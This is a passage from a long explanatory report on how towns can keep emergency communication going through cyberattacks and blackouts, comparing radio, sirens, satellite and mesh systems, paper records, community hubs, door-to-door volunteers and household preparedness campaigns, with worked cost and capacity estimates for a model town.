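A correction should go out on a channel the attackers don't control and begin with what to do, because some people will stop reading there. After a fake all-clear, Ashford's utility might write: "Ashford Water notice no. 4, Tuesday 2 PM. KEEP BOILING tap water. A text saying the water is safe is false; we did not send it. Pressure fell at 6 AM, and we do not know why. We will post test results at 6 PM at the fire station and on 98.1 FM."

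The message is about 250 characters, so it fits in a US phone alert, on a sheet of paper and into a few seconds of radio. It leaves out any guess about hackers, which the utility might have to take back. If the test results aren't ready at six, someone still has to go on the air then and give a new time, because residents who hear nothing will look for an answer elsewhere.

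## Which broadcast and radio systems should communities keep?

Residents can check one channel against another only if at least two are working. When the internet and the mobile network are down, a town has two kinds of system left. FM and AM radio, sirens and loudspeaker vans are one-way, so they reach everybody in range but nobody can reply. Amateur radio, emergency-service radio, satellite phones and pocket text devices are two-way, so a village that has lost its bridge can ask for insulin, but they carry far fewer messages. A town needs both kinds because broadcasters can announce only what somebody has told them.

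### The BBC's plan for a long blackout

On November 7, 2026, the BBC reported how it would keep broadcasting during a "black sky" event. *What Is 'Black Sky' and Why Is the UK Preparing for Days* (Ruchica S) defines this as a power cut long and wide enough to disrupt other essential services. Under the BBC's plan, which only a few managers know in full, about 100 staff would run an emergency radio studio and keep in touch by satellite phone. The studio has its own food, water and fuel and can work for at least 72 hours without mains power or the internet. Generators would power the FM transmitters, some of which have diesel tanks of up to 40,000 litres, according to the Greek news site Newpost's *Βρετανία: Το μυστικό σχέδιο του BBC* (2026).

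Presenters would read guidance that officials had prepared in advance on making drinking water last, keeping food without a refrigerator, and dealing with waste. Having it ready could save hours, but nobody can write in advance whether a particular town's water is safe that day. Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC's deputy director-general, told a House of Lords committee in June that the BBC would concentrate on two main radio frequencies in a national outage and could also broadcast local information on its local stations (National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). Somebody in the town would still have to get the facts to the station without a phone or email, and public accounts of the plan don't cover how.

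The studio's guaranteed three days of running time might not be enough. By the end of 2026, Great Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. If a restart took the full five days, the last areas would get power back two days after the studio's guaranteed time ended.

Fuel probably doesn't limit how long the biggest transmitters can run. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre, so 40,000 litres would yield about 140,000 kilowatt-hours. At a guessed draw of 200 kilowatts, a site could run for 700 hours, or 29 days. Smaller tanks, and the food and water for 100 people, would run out much sooner.

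An attacker can easily jam or imitate an FM station on one street, but doing so across a county is hard. An FM receiver locks on to the stronger of two signals on the same frequency, and over open ground a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. A pirate transmitter of power p, at distance D from a station of power P, therefore drowns out the station only within about D × √(p/P). A 100-watt pirate transmitter 30 km from a 250,000-watt station would drown it out only within 30 × √0.0004, or 0.6 km. To reach the whole county, an attacker has to get into the studio or its link to the transmitter, as hackers did in Houston in 2025.

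FM radio kept working in a British blackout in December 2015, when a flood knocked out a substation in Lancaster and cut power to about 61,000 properties. Mobile and internet connections failed widely. The local station The Bay moved upstairs from its flooded studio and stayed on the air with a generator and one phone line, according to Ruchica S. Davies, who also cited emergency radio programs that the BBC has launched for listeners in Sudan, Gaza and Iran. Those programs show that the BBC can start a service quickly, but not how many people heard it.

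### Who can still hear it

Only 23% of people in Britain have an FM radio at home that runs without mains power, according to government research reported in RadioToday's *Emergency radio advice sparks surge in sales of FM receivers* (2026). This figure excludes car radios and phones. In mainland Spain, about half of adults had a battery radio when the 2025 blackout began. The two surveys used different questions, but a gap this large is probably real.

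The share in Britain may be rising. The government's *Be Ready Checklist* (2026), launched in October, includes a battery or wind-up FM radio. The retailer Robert Dyas then sold 160% more radios than in the week before, and Maplin sold 92% more than a month earlier. Neither chain said how many radios it sold, so it is unclear how much the 23% share has changed.

The official checklist names FM, while the BBC's Davies told the Lords that a set with both FM and digital radio (DAB) would be ideal. An FM-only set can receive the emergency broadcasts, but many stations now broadcast only digitally, according to RadioToday.

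Radio owners also have to know where to tune. Health officials said in 2025 that emergency broadcasts would be limited to BBC Radio 2 and Radio 4, according to JOE's *Government issues stark advice of what to do*. Both stations use different FM frequencies in different places. The October guidance names no single emergency frequency and tells households to note the frequencies of the stations they use. Households could write these on tape on the back of the radio.

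A member of the Lords committee cited evidence that the share of people likely to turn to national television in an emergency had fallen from 82% to 51%, while the share who would message family and friends had risen from 33% to 50%. A long blackout would cut off both television and messaging.

### US stations that can carry a presidential warning

FEMA has equipped 77 US radio stations, known as Primary Entry Point stations, to keep broadcasting through a catastrophe. It says together they reach more than 90% of the population. FEMA gives them backup transmitters, generators and fuel, and has added shelters at some so staff can keep working through a nuclear, chemical or biological event. Many are high-power AM stations, whose signals travel hundreds of miles at night.

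Through the Emergency Alert System, FEMA would send a president's message to designated radio stations. Other broadcasters monitor those stations and repeat the message automatically, so it can spread without the internet. No president is known to have used the system in a real emergency. In the first national test, on November 9, 2011, about four in five broadcasters and cable companies received the message. FEMA has since added an internet route.

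A hardened station suits a message that is the same for everyone, but NOAA Weather Radio is more useful for one town's boil-water notice. This federal service has more than 1,000 transmitters that reach about 95% of the population, and officials can use it to warn of chemical spills as well as storms. A receiver costs around $30 and sounds an alarm automatically, so it can wake people at night without a phone or siren.

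### Sirens and loudspeaker vans

People outdoors can hear a siren from up to about a mile away, but it only alerts them that something is wrong. In Sweden, the public warning signal means that people should go indoors, close the windows and turn on the radio station P4 for instructions.

Without that second step, people may guess wrong. During the Lahaina fire in August 2023, Maui's emergency manager chose not to sound the sirens because people on the coast associate them with tsunamis, and he feared that residents would run uphill into the flames.

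Attackers can also set off sirens. Late one night in April 2017, someone triggered all 156 of Dallas's sirens, apparently by imitating the radio signal that controls them. The alarms went on for more than an hour and a half, and thousands of people called 911.

Fixed loudspeakers can broadcast spoken instructions. In Minamisanriku, Japan, on March 11, 2011, a town employee named Miki Endo kept telling residents over the loudspeakers to run to high ground until the tsunami reached her building. She died, and survivors have credited her with saving their lives.

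Loudspeaker vans, which Berlin's police used in January 2026, need no equipment in people's homes, but they are slow. Suppose Ashford has 60 km of streets and a van drives at 10 km/h so that people can make out the words. One van would need six hours to cover every street, and four vans would need an hour and a half. That is quick enough for a boil-water notice but too slow for a gas leak. Deaf residents, and many people behind double glazing, will miss the message.

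### Amateur and emergency-service radio

Amateur radio operators pass an exam, hold a license and own their equipment. Many can run it for days from a car battery and a solar panel. Their ordinary voice traffic is analogue, and with the right antenna it can cross a valley or an ocean without using any company's network.

After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the American Red Cross asked for 50 radio operators, and more than 20 went. They sent out survivors' names by shortwave so relatives would know who was alive. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, volunteers spent days passing on medical needs, road conditions and requests to check on people through a radio relay on Mount Mitchell, North Carolina. There seems to be no full count of the messages sent in either disaster.

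One voice channel can carry at most about 40 short written messages an hour if each takes 90 seconds to read out and confirm. At that rate, a single "we are safe" message from each of Ashford's 4,000 households would take 100 hours. Operators can send lists much faster as data, but voice is best for a few urgent requests. Anyone can listen in, which helps to spread news but exposes patients' details. Anyone with a cheap handset can also claim to be somebody else.

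Police and fire services have their own digital radio networks, which usually work when the public mobile network doesn't. Residents can't listen to encrypted ones like Britain's Airwave, so these help the public only through the officers who use them. The networks can also fail, as Portugal's SIRESP did when flames destroyed cables during the 2017 Pedrógão Grande fire, which killed more than 60 people. In the United States, the FirstNet service for emergency crews runs on AT&T's network, and a bomb outside an AT&T building in Nashville on Christmas Day 2020 cut it off in parts of the region. Sharing a commercial network is cheaper and gives crews faster data, but a single failure can then cut off both the police and the public.

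### Satellites and mesh devices

Satellite phones are digital, but they don't need local masts, cables or mains power. They need a clear view of the sky, a charged battery and a paid subscription. Before Hurricane Katrina, most Louisiana parishes gave up their state-provided satellite phones after the state stopped paying the monthly fee of about $65 each.

Many newer mobile phones can also send short texts by satellite. Apple added this to recent iPhones ten days before Hurricane Helene came ashore, and people in the North Carolina mountains used it to tell relatives they were alive. Apple does not seem to have published how many people used it.

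A satellite internet terminal such as Starlink can serve a whole room. It still relies on the internet, but not on local cables and masts. Alex Towers of the British phone company BT told the Lords committee that when a Scottish island lost its undersea cable earlier in 2026, BT provided a temporary satellite service until a ship could make the repair. But satellite networks have a central weak point. In February 2022, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia disabled tens of thousands of Viasat modems across Europe in one morning.

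Mesh devices are small digital radios that pass short texts from one device to the next until the texts reach the recipient. They cost roughly $30 to $100 each and need no mast, license or subscription. Each hop typically covers a few kilometers, or much more from a hilltop. Most owners type messages on a phone connected to the device by Bluetooth.

Mesh radios share one slow channel. At the usual setting of Meshtastic, the best-known free software for them, a 200-character text takes about two seconds to send. If ten radios within range of one another each repeat it, the message occupies the channel for about 20 seconds. If the channel can be busy only a quarter of the time before messages start to collide, it carries about 45 messages an hour, roughly as many as one amateur voice channel. That could link a town hall, a clinic and three fire stations, but not 4,000 households.

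Hobbyists set up mesh devices after Hurricane Helene, but records of how many messages they carried are hard to find, so the case for mesh rests more on its design than on its track record. Security also varies. In *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (2021), Martin Albrecht and colleagues showed that attackers could impersonate users of Bridgefy, an app that linked phones directly by Bluetooth, and shut down its network with a single message. Meshtastic's default public channel uses a publicly known key, so a town should set its own.

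### What broadcasters and phone companies are switching off

BBC Radio 4 stopped broadcasting on long wave on June 27, 2026. The equipment's owner had said it was near the end of its life, and few people still listened, according to WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026). Long wave covered most of Britain from three sites, so engineers had very few generators to refuel. It once had a formal role in national attack warnings, but few homes still had a receiver, according to *BBC Announce the Cessation of Longwave Broadcasting* by SBARC, an amateur radio club. Sailors lose the most, because FM doesn't carry far out to sea (Campaign to Keep Longwave, *BBC now expects to close Radio 4 LW during 2026*, 2025). For people on land, the closure seems defensible because the emergency plan uses FM.

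The BBC also ended medium wave (AM) broadcasts in Jersey and Guernsey on March 31, saying they duplicated other services (WorldDAB's *BBC to close Radio Jersey and Radio Guernsey MW transmitters*). Norway went further and ended national FM, region by region, during 2017. Its government said that FM cost eight times as much per station as digital radio, which offered 22 national stations instead of five. However, old FM sets and car radios can no longer receive the national stations.

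Britain may switch off broadcast television by 2034 and deliver channels over the internet instead. The government and BT argue that most viewers will have moved to internet television by then. Arqiva's *Television, Resilience and National Security* warns that putting television on the same infrastructure as everything else is risky. Arqiva runs the transmitters, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them, but its argument is reasonable for attacks that leave the power grid running. Most televisions are off in a blackout anyway, but after the switch-off, an attack on the internet alone would also take out television.

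BT has moved about 92% of its landline customers off the old copper phone network, which works without mains power at home. Towers told the Lords that manufacturers no longer make parts for it, so engineers take them from one area to repair the network in another, and that the new lines have half as many faults. BT is moving vulnerable customers last, including people over 75 and those with no mobile signal, and gives them a unit with its own battery. For everyone else, the official advice that a corded phone might still work in a power cut (*Power cuts*) applies to fewer homes every month. Mobile phones are a weak substitute in a power cut. Ofcom estimates that about two thirds of people could make emergency calls in an outage of up to an hour, and that only around 5% of masts have enough backup power for six hours.

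In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a bill on September 15, 2026 that would require AM radio in every new passenger car at no extra charge (Talkers, *AM Radio Act Passes in the House*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate, which had little time left before the midterm elections (Coats, *Radio Celebrates as House Passes AM For Every Vehicle Act*, 2026). Electric motors interfere with AM reception, and some carmakers had dropped AM radio from electric models. The Center for Automotive Research estimated that fixing the interference would cost the industry about $3.8 billion by 2030. Carmakers also dispute that AM still matters (Hughes, *Baseball Fans Rejoice, AM Radio For Every Vehicle Act Passes House*, 2026). After the 2023 national alert test, a technology industry survey found that 95% of people who received the alert got it on a phone and about 1% on AM radio.

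That survey measured a day when every phone mast had power, but supporters of the bill are concerned with days when masts fail. Seven former heads of FEMA have backed them because AM reaches furthest with the fewest working transmitters. Most households also already have a battery-powered radio in their car, which they can run for hours. Broadcasters gain from the mandate too.

Public stations are losing money at the same time. Congress withdrew $1.1 billion in federal funding in July 2025. Supporters of the cut said that the national networks were biased and that taxpayers needn't fund media when so much is available. Rural stations depended on the money most. As the Senate debated the cut, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Alaska set off a tsunami warning, and Senator Lisa Murkowski pointed out that public stations were relaying it. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed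 the money, voted in January 2026 to dissolve.

### What a town should pay for

The costs in the table are rough, and they leave out systems that a national government pays for.

| System | Technology | Reach | Running time without mains | Cost and skill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local FM station | Analogue | A town or county | Days, with a generator and fuel | About $15,000 for a generator; staff already trained | Hijacked studio link; few battery radios |
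| High-power AM station | Analogue | A region, and further at night | Weeks at the hardened US sites | No cost to the town | Too broad for one town's news |
| Siren | Usually a coded radio trigger | About a mile, outdoors | Depends on its battery | About $30,000 each; little skill | Gives no instruction |
| Loudspeaker van | Analogue | One street at a time | As long as it has fuel | A few hundred dollars; little skill | Slow |
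| Amateur radio | Analogue voice or digital data | Across town or worldwide | Days | Volunteers' own sets; exam and practice | Few messages; impostors |
| Emergency-service radio | Digital, own masts or a commercial network | Crews only | As long as the masts | No extra cost; staff already trained | Shared cables; residents can't hear it |
| Satellite phone or terminal | Digital, no local masts | Anywhere with open sky | Days for a phone; a terminal needs a generator or large battery | About $500 to $1,000 plus a monthly fee; some practice | Central failure; lapsed subscription |
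| Mesh devices | Digital, no masts | A few kilometers per hop | A day or more; longer with solar | $30 to $100 each; some setup | Few messages; little record |

Ashford would get the most for its money by helping a local FM station stay on the air and making sure people can hear it. A $15,000 generator, 400 battery radios at $20 each for residents who are alone or have no car, and a $500 satellite terminal with a year's subscription at $100 a month would cost about $24,700. The town could use the terminal to reach the station, the state and its suppliers. If the terminal fails, two or three local amateur radio operators who practice with the fire department could handle some of this communication at almost no cost. Mesh devices are cheap enough to try, but the town shouldn't rely on them until it has tested them.

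Four sirens at $30,000 each would cost $120,000, almost five times as much as everything else combined. They would add little in a water outage, but if a chlorine tank is next to a housing estate, Ashford should buy at least one, because few residents will be listening to the radio in the middle of the night.

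## Which people, places and paper records should communities keep?

A radio station can announce that the water is unsafe only after somebody has tested it, and a deaf man on the sixth floor learns about it only if somebody climbs the stairs to tell him. A town therefore needs people and records to get facts from the treatment plant to every household, and questions from households back to the plant. Most of this is cheap to buy, and the main burden is the time people spend practicing and keeping lists up to date.

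### Staff who can run the plant by hand

On December 23, 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies, opened breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. They also flooded phone lines with fake calls so that customers couldn't get through. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They then ran the substations manually for months.

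Workers at the equipment can also collect information that an intruder can't alter. A water operator who no longer trusts the control-room screen can read a pressure gauge on a hydrant, look into a tank, and measure chlorine with a handheld meter that costs about $500. Tests for germs take longer because a lab usually has to grow the bacteria for 18 to 24 hours. On the first afternoon, the utility might truthfully tell residents: "At 3 PM our staff found normal pressure and chlorine at all six places they checked. Germ tests will be ready by 5 PM tomorrow. Boil your water until then."

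Operators lose this ability if they don't use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over when something goes wrong. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and recognizing instrument failures. The sample was small, and running a waterworks is different from flying a plane. But if plant operators are similar, they will remember how to turn a valve and struggle to say what the whole system is doing, which is what the public needs to know.

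Manual operation also needs more people. If a utility has five sites that each need an operator day and night, it must fill ten 12-hour shifts a day, and six operators can fill only six of them. The utility would have to send staff from site to site or borrow some from neighboring utilities, which may be under attack in the same week. Practice is affordable by comparison. Training six operators for one day every three months, at $300 a day each, costs $7,200 a year.

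### What to keep on paper

When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminum maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019, some plants kept working from printed orders, and retired employees who knew the older methods came back to help. A town hall also needs paper records it can work from if it loses its computers.

A paper contact list is the cheapest item to keep. In the Cabinet Office's spring 2026 survey, 48% of British adults with a mobile phone had stored emergency contacts or medical details in it, but only 29% of adults had important numbers or information on paper. Officials probably also store contacts on their phones more often than on paper. Their list should include street addresses as well as phone numbers, because someone will have to visit in person if the phones stop working.

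A printed map showing which streets each pumping station supplies lets staff tell callers whether a notice applies to them. Pre-written notices save time and prevent mistakes, such as telling people to boil water that contains a chemical. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes free templates for common types of notice. Before an emergency, the town can fill in everything except the time, area and reason, and have the translations checked.

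Paper plans can be useless if nobody has thought them through. In March 2011, the emergency manual at Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, Japan, listed a vacant lot or park as the tsunami evacuation site but didn't specify which one. Staff kept the children in the schoolyard for most of the 50 minutes before the wave arrived, and 74 of the 108 pupils died.

In the same city, the local newspaper, the *Ishinomaki Hibi Shimbun*, couldn't print, so for six days its reporters wrote the news with marker pens on large sheets of paper and posted copies at evacuation centers.

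Notices for a few boards can be handwritten, but notices for every home need a printer. At four notices to a page, 8,000 households need 2,000 sheets, which take 3 hours and 20 minutes to print at 10 sheets a minute. A laser printer can draw around 1,000 watts and needs a generator, while an inkjet uses perhaps 30 watts and can run from a portable battery. A printer with refillable ink tanks, a battery and the paper might cost $600. Many offices now print over the network, which may be down, so the notices have to be stored on the laptop and the printer has to work by cable.

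The town could also print the boil-water notices in advance and leave a space for the date. It would have to lock them up, because someone could use stolen blanks to issue a false notice.

### Community hubs

A community hub is a place, named in advance, where residents go for information and help when services fail. Existing hubs differ mostly in how much the authorities provide.

| Hub | Who runs it | What residents find there | Main weakness |
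|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington, New Zealand: community emergency hubs | Residents | A guide, a map, radios and one another | Nobody is obliged to turn up |
| Berlin: "lighthouses" and information points | City districts | Official information and a way to report an emergency; backup power at the lighthouses | Residents may not know where they are |
| Ukraine: Points of Invincibility | Emergency services, councils and businesses | Heat, water, phone charging and often internet | Expensive; quality has varied |
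| Netherlands: emergency support points | Municipalities and regional safety authorities | Information and a way to call for help | Hardly any record yet in a real emergency |

Wellington's model is the cheapest. WREMO, which manages emergencies for the region's nine councils, tells residents to expect no official help and no stored food, water or blankets at a community emergency hub. They can gather what they need from neighbors, because communities are already "full of beds with blankets on them". According to *Supporting Each Other in a Disaster*, the kit for the Thorndon district is kept in a school and contains a printed guide, a local map, stationery, an AM/FM radio, a two-way VHF radio, and lanyards showing each person's job. A community could assemble a similar kit for perhaps $500 to $1,000. The guides are local. For example, WREMO's *Churton Park and Glenside Community Emergency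 Hub Guide* (2022) covers only two suburbs.

Ukraine opened thousands of Points of Invincibility in November 2022, when Russian strikes on the grid left millions of people without power. They are the best evidence that hubs can work at scale, although within days President Zelensky publicly complained that many of those in Kyiv were not good enough. A town copying one would need a generator, heating, a satellite link and round-the-clock staff, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars per site. Gathering people in one place also exposes them to physical attack. In March 2023 a Russian missile hit a point in Kostiantynivka and killed five people. This danger is much smaller when the attack is only on computer systems.

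Berlin's experience suggests that residents may not know their hubs exist. On January 27, 2026, three weeks after power returned to the south-west of the city, a member of the state parliament from the governing Christian Democrats asked who knew about the information points that supplement Berlin's "lighthouse" hubs (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Katastrophenschutz-Informationspunkte als Ergänzung der Leuchttürme*, 2026). In April, a member from another party asked whether the lighthouses were ready to operate (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Betriebsbereitschaft der Katastrophenschutz-Leuchttürme*, 2026). These questions don't prove that any site failed, but they are the right ones to ask about a hub. A sign on the door and a line on the water bill would help residents learn that it exists.

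Nobody seems to have compared towns that have hubs with similar towns that don't. *Exploring the Role of Community Emergency Hubs in Improving Neighbourhood Disaster Resilience* uses qualitative data from Wellington and Southland, which can help explain how hubs operate but not how much difference they make. The main argument for basing a hub on a box in a school is that it costs so little. Even if residents do nothing else with it, they have an agreed place to look for the notice.

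### Knocking on 8,000 doors

Some people can't get to a hub, so volunteers have to visit them. If each pair of volunteers visits 30 households an hour, a town of 8,000 households would need 67 pairs, or 134 people, to reach everyone in four hours. Four pairs could reach the 400 households most in need in about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

| Task | Doors | Doors per pair per hour | Pairs needed to finish in four hours | Time with only four pairs |
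|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every household | 8,000 | 30 | 67 | 66 hours 40 minutes |
| The 400 most in need | 400 | 30 | 4 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The same 400, with six minutes at each | 400 | 10 | 10 | 10 hours |
| 200 street contacts, who then tell 40 households each | 200 | 15 | 4 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Few towns could find 134 volunteers in the first hour, but most could find eight. Those eight should go to the 400 households, while radio, notices and neighbors reach most of the others. This only works if the town already knows which 400 households to visit.

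At thirty doors an hour, a pair has two minutes for each door, including the walk. That is enough time to tell a healthy adult to boil their water, but an old woman with poor hearing may need to hear the message twice and have somebody fill the kettle. At six minutes a door, the town needs ten pairs instead of four. The street contacts in the last row would reach the whole town faster. Each could visit 40 neighbors alone in about an hour and 20 minutes, so everybody would have the message within five hours. However, the town would have to recruit 200 reliable people beforehand and replace those who move away.

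The best experimental evidence that a visit persuades people comes from elections. Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2000) randomly assigned about 30,000 voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to visits, letters, phone calls or nothing. A doorstep conversation raised turnout by almost nine percentage points among the people it reached, and each letter raised it by about half a point. But canvassers got an answer at fewer than a third of the homes they tried. More people would be home during an outage, and they would be more eager to talk, but volunteers should still leave a printed notice wherever no one answers and mark the home on their sheet for a second visit.

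A visit sometimes helps only if the visitor can do more than talk. On the night of July 14, 2021, floodwater drowned 12 ground-floor residents of a home for disabled people in Sinzig, Germany, where one member of staff was on duty for two buildings. Four pairs of visitors can't carry 400 people out of a flood or chlorine leak, so their list should mark who can't leave without help, and the fire service should have those addresses first.

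### Lists of residents who need help

Britain already has a version of this list. Gas, water and electricity companies keep a Priority Services Register of customers who may need extra support. In the Cabinet Office's survey, 38% of people said that someone in their household was on at least one company's register. If the town of 8,000 had the same share, its list would have 3,040 households, and visiting them all within four hours would take 26 pairs of visitors. That list would be useful for sending out bottled water but much too long for deciding whom to visit first. For that, the town needs a short list of people who live alone, depend on powered medical equipment, can't use the stairs or can't hear an announcement.

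Keeping a list of frail people who live alone raises a strong privacy objection, because burglars and fraudsters could use it. Criminals stole emergency contact data in the CodeRED theft of 2025. Some disabled people also don't want officials or neighbors to know about their condition. If the list includes only people who are comfortable signing up, volunteers may assume that everybody else is fine.

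Since 2013, Japan has required municipalities to keep lists of residents who need help to evacuate, after disabled people died at about twice the rate of other residents in the 2011 tsunami. Municipalities share a person's name with neighborhood groups in advance if the person agrees, and can release it without consent once a disaster threatens the person's life.

A town could apply the same rule with sealed envelopes. If it divided 400 households into 20 sheets by neighborhood, a lost sheet would expose 20 households instead of 400. The fire station could keep the envelopes in a locked cabinet, where remote thieves couldn't copy them but someone with a key could. It could also record each time someone opens an envelope and replace the sheets every three months.

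Berlin's January power outage shows why communities need a list of vulnerable people as well as a plan for their care. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (2026) reproduces a state legislator's complaint that the government had said district plans guaranteed care for vulnerable people, and that the outage had shown otherwise. That is one politician's charge. Land Berlin's *15. Verstößebericht 2026* (2026), an official report on violations of disabled people's rights, concentrates on what happened to them in the same outage.

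### Volunteers who collect rumors and bring back answers

Volunteers who go door to door hear what people believe, so a town can use them to find and answer rumors. The Communication Initiative's *Rumour Has It* summarizes a guide from the CDAC Network, a group of aid organizations that work on communication in disasters. The guide divides the work into listening, verifying and engaging. Volunteers first decide where to listen and record what they hear in a logbook. Someone then decides which rumors need a response, and finds and compares reliable sources. Finally, volunteers send back an answer through a channel that the affected people use, and check that they have understood it. The guide encourages a "good enough" approach, in which an organization starts with quick, simple steps and adds to them.

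In a water outage, the first page of the logbook might look like this.

| Heard at | What people are saying | What could happen if they act on it | Who can answer | Answer to take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15, bus station | Boiling makes the water safe, whatever is in it | Somebody drinks a chemical | Duty chemist | "Boiling kills germs. It does not remove chemicals. If we find any, the notice will say DO NOT DRINK." |
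| 10:40, mosque | The school is giving out water | A wasted walk, and a crowd | School caretaker | "Not yet. A truck arrives at 2 PM." |
| 11:05, school gate | The Iranian family on Mill Road is involved | Somebody attacks them | Police | "There is no evidence of this. Officers are visiting the family." |
| 11:20, café | The mayor has left town | Very little | Nobody needs to | None for now |

The last column matters most, since people who report a rumor and never hear back will probably stop reporting. The logbook can also reveal a fault. If three people on one street say the water smells, the utility should send somebody there, whatever the rumored cause.

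Aid workers have used the method in several emergencies. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, the media charity Internews ran a service called DeySay, in which health workers and volunteers reported rumors by text message and staff sent checked information about them to local journalists. These projects show that volunteers can collect rumors quickly, but no controlled study seems to have tested whether they change what people do. DeySay relied on a phone network. Without one, volunteers have to walk back to the hub, so an answer might take two hours to reach the street where the question was asked.

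They also need to speak the town's languages. When the remains of Hurricane Ida flooded New York City in September 2021, 11 people drowned in basement apartments, several of them from immigrant families. The phone alerts went out only in English and Spanish, which some of the people in most danger would have had difficulty reading. The water rose so fast that translated alerts might not have saved anyone. Translation software helps as long as the service is running. In April 2025 the US National Weather Service stopped its automated translations for several weeks because its contract with an AI translation company had lapsed.

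A town could ask two speakers of each common language to be on call, in case one is away. They would check the pre-written notices in advance and go out with the volunteers in an emergency. Paying ten people $200 a year each would cost $2,000, and it is fairer than expecting a bilingual teenager to interpret for free.

### Practice and volunteers

People forget skills they don't use. Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of skill loss in 1998 and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training, a very large drop. They lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones. A volunteer who took one course in 2024 will probably still be able to go door to door but not remember which form to fill in.

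The best-known evidence for drills comes from Kamaishi, a Japanese city where the 2011 tsunami killed about 1,000 people. Almost all of its roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived, after years of lessons and drills that taught them to run uphill without waiting for instructions. Comparing their survival rate with that of adults isn't quite fair, because the children were mostly together, awake and able to run. Reviews of emergency exercises in health services find that participants usually feel better prepared afterward, but few studies have measured whether they did better in a real emergency.

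Exercises are also wasted if nobody acts on what they reveal. Driscoll (2026) writes in *Action stations* that few recommendations from Britain's pandemic exercises led to meaningful action. The best-known, Exercise Cygnus in 2016, found that the country's preparations were "not sufficient". A town can avoid this by choosing one thing to fix after each drill and testing it in the next. In Ōtaki, north of Wellington, residents practiced opening a hub in a library in June and planned to use the feedback for the next event, according to Ōtaki Today.

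The number of regular volunteers is falling in some countries. The United States had about 898,000 volunteer firefighters in 1984 and 677,000 in 2020, while calls to fire departments roughly tripled. In England, the share of adults who volunteer through a group at least once a month fell from 27% in 2013–14 to 16% in 2021–22.

Willingness to help in an emergency is much higher. The Cabinet Office found that 71% of British adults would volunteer to help their neighborhood recover if it was safe, and that 41% had helped a neighbor in an earlier crisis, including the Covid-19 pandemic. But only 8% belonged to a group active in emergencies, and 67% didn't know of one nearby. If the town of 8,000 households has 14,000 adults, 8% of them is 1,120 people, more than eight times the 134 needed to knock on every door. Even if the true number is half that, it would have enough volunteers but would need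 a way to gather them when phones are dead. The town can agree at no cost that volunteers will go to the library without waiting for a call if the power and phones fail together.

### Do household campaigns change what people do?

Volunteers can wait to visit households that have water and a working radio. Governments run campaigns to increase the number of such households, with mixed results. The US Ready campaign began in 2003, but in Federal Emergency Management Agency surveys, the share of Americans taking the recommended steps hardly changed from 2007 to 2012.

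Britain's Be Ready campaign quickly raised sales of emergency supplies in October 2026. In the first ten days, sales of canned and jarred goods rose by 37% and those of hand sanitizer by 83%, according to Worldpanel research cited in *Bottled water sales up 67 per cent after Be Ready campaign launch* (Ingham, 2026). These increases are relative to the same days in 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Shoppers Buy More Emergency Supplies After Readiness Campaign*). The supermarket chain Iceland sold 40% more canned food over the first weekend, and the electronics retailer Maplin sold 284% more flashlights than a month earlier, according to *Tinned food sales up 40 per cent at Iceland after stock-up call* (Ingham, 2026).

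People also took out cash, which the campaign recommends in case card payments fail. *British households are hoarding emergency supplies* (Ma, 2026) cites Bank of England data showing up to £700 million of extra cash in five weeks, about twice the usual pace. That is only about £25 per household. The campaign may not be the only cause, since October also brought a wave of cyberattacks and a warning from the defense secretary, Wes Streeting, that an adversary could attack by 2030.

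People can buy supplies and still be unprepared, and they overestimate what they have. In the Cabinet Office's survey, 37% of people said they had enough bottled water at home for three days. Based on the number of liters they reported, only 4% had enough for three days at three liters per person per day, and 82% didn't have enough for one day. YouGov's *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile* may therefore overstate how prepared the country is. The Cabinet Office's survey took place before the campaign, so repeating it in spring 2027 would show whether the purchases lasted.

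The survey also suggests that advice works better on people who go looking for it. Only 23% of adults remembered seeing preparedness advice in the previous year, and 56% of them said they had acted on it, compared with 74% of those who had visited the government's website. According to a University of Leeds briefing, people's expectations of future risk depend heavily on recent weather, so the best time to hand out a checklist is probably the week after a storm.

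### Does advice to prepare frighten people?

In February 2003 US officials advised households to keep plastic sheeting and duct tape in case of a chemical attack, and anxious customers emptied hardware stores of both. Driscoll writes that the British minister Rachel Reeves urged people in March 2026 to prepare for high energy bills, but soon backed off for fear of seeming to nag or encourage panic buying.

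The October figures are reassuring on this point. Worldpanel found that about 400,000 more people a day bought canned meat, but the typical purchase stayed at 500 grams. Fewer than a third of households bought any bottled water that month. Sales grew because more shoppers added an item or two. The extra buying still affected shops, and EconoTimes reports separate data showing more gaps on the shelves for water and milk.

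Sales figures don't measure worry, though. In the spring survey, 19% of people said they might avoid preparing because thinking about emergencies was stressful, and a louder campaign could put off more people. Official plans can also lead to rumors, as when a US military target of 90 days became a prediction of a 90-day blackout.

The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) gave storms and wildfires as reasons to prepare, while Streeting gave cyberattacks, so households could reasonably wonder what the government knew. The safest approach is probably to repeat the same routine advice every year, so that people don't take it as a sign of a new threat.

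### Households that can't afford to prepare

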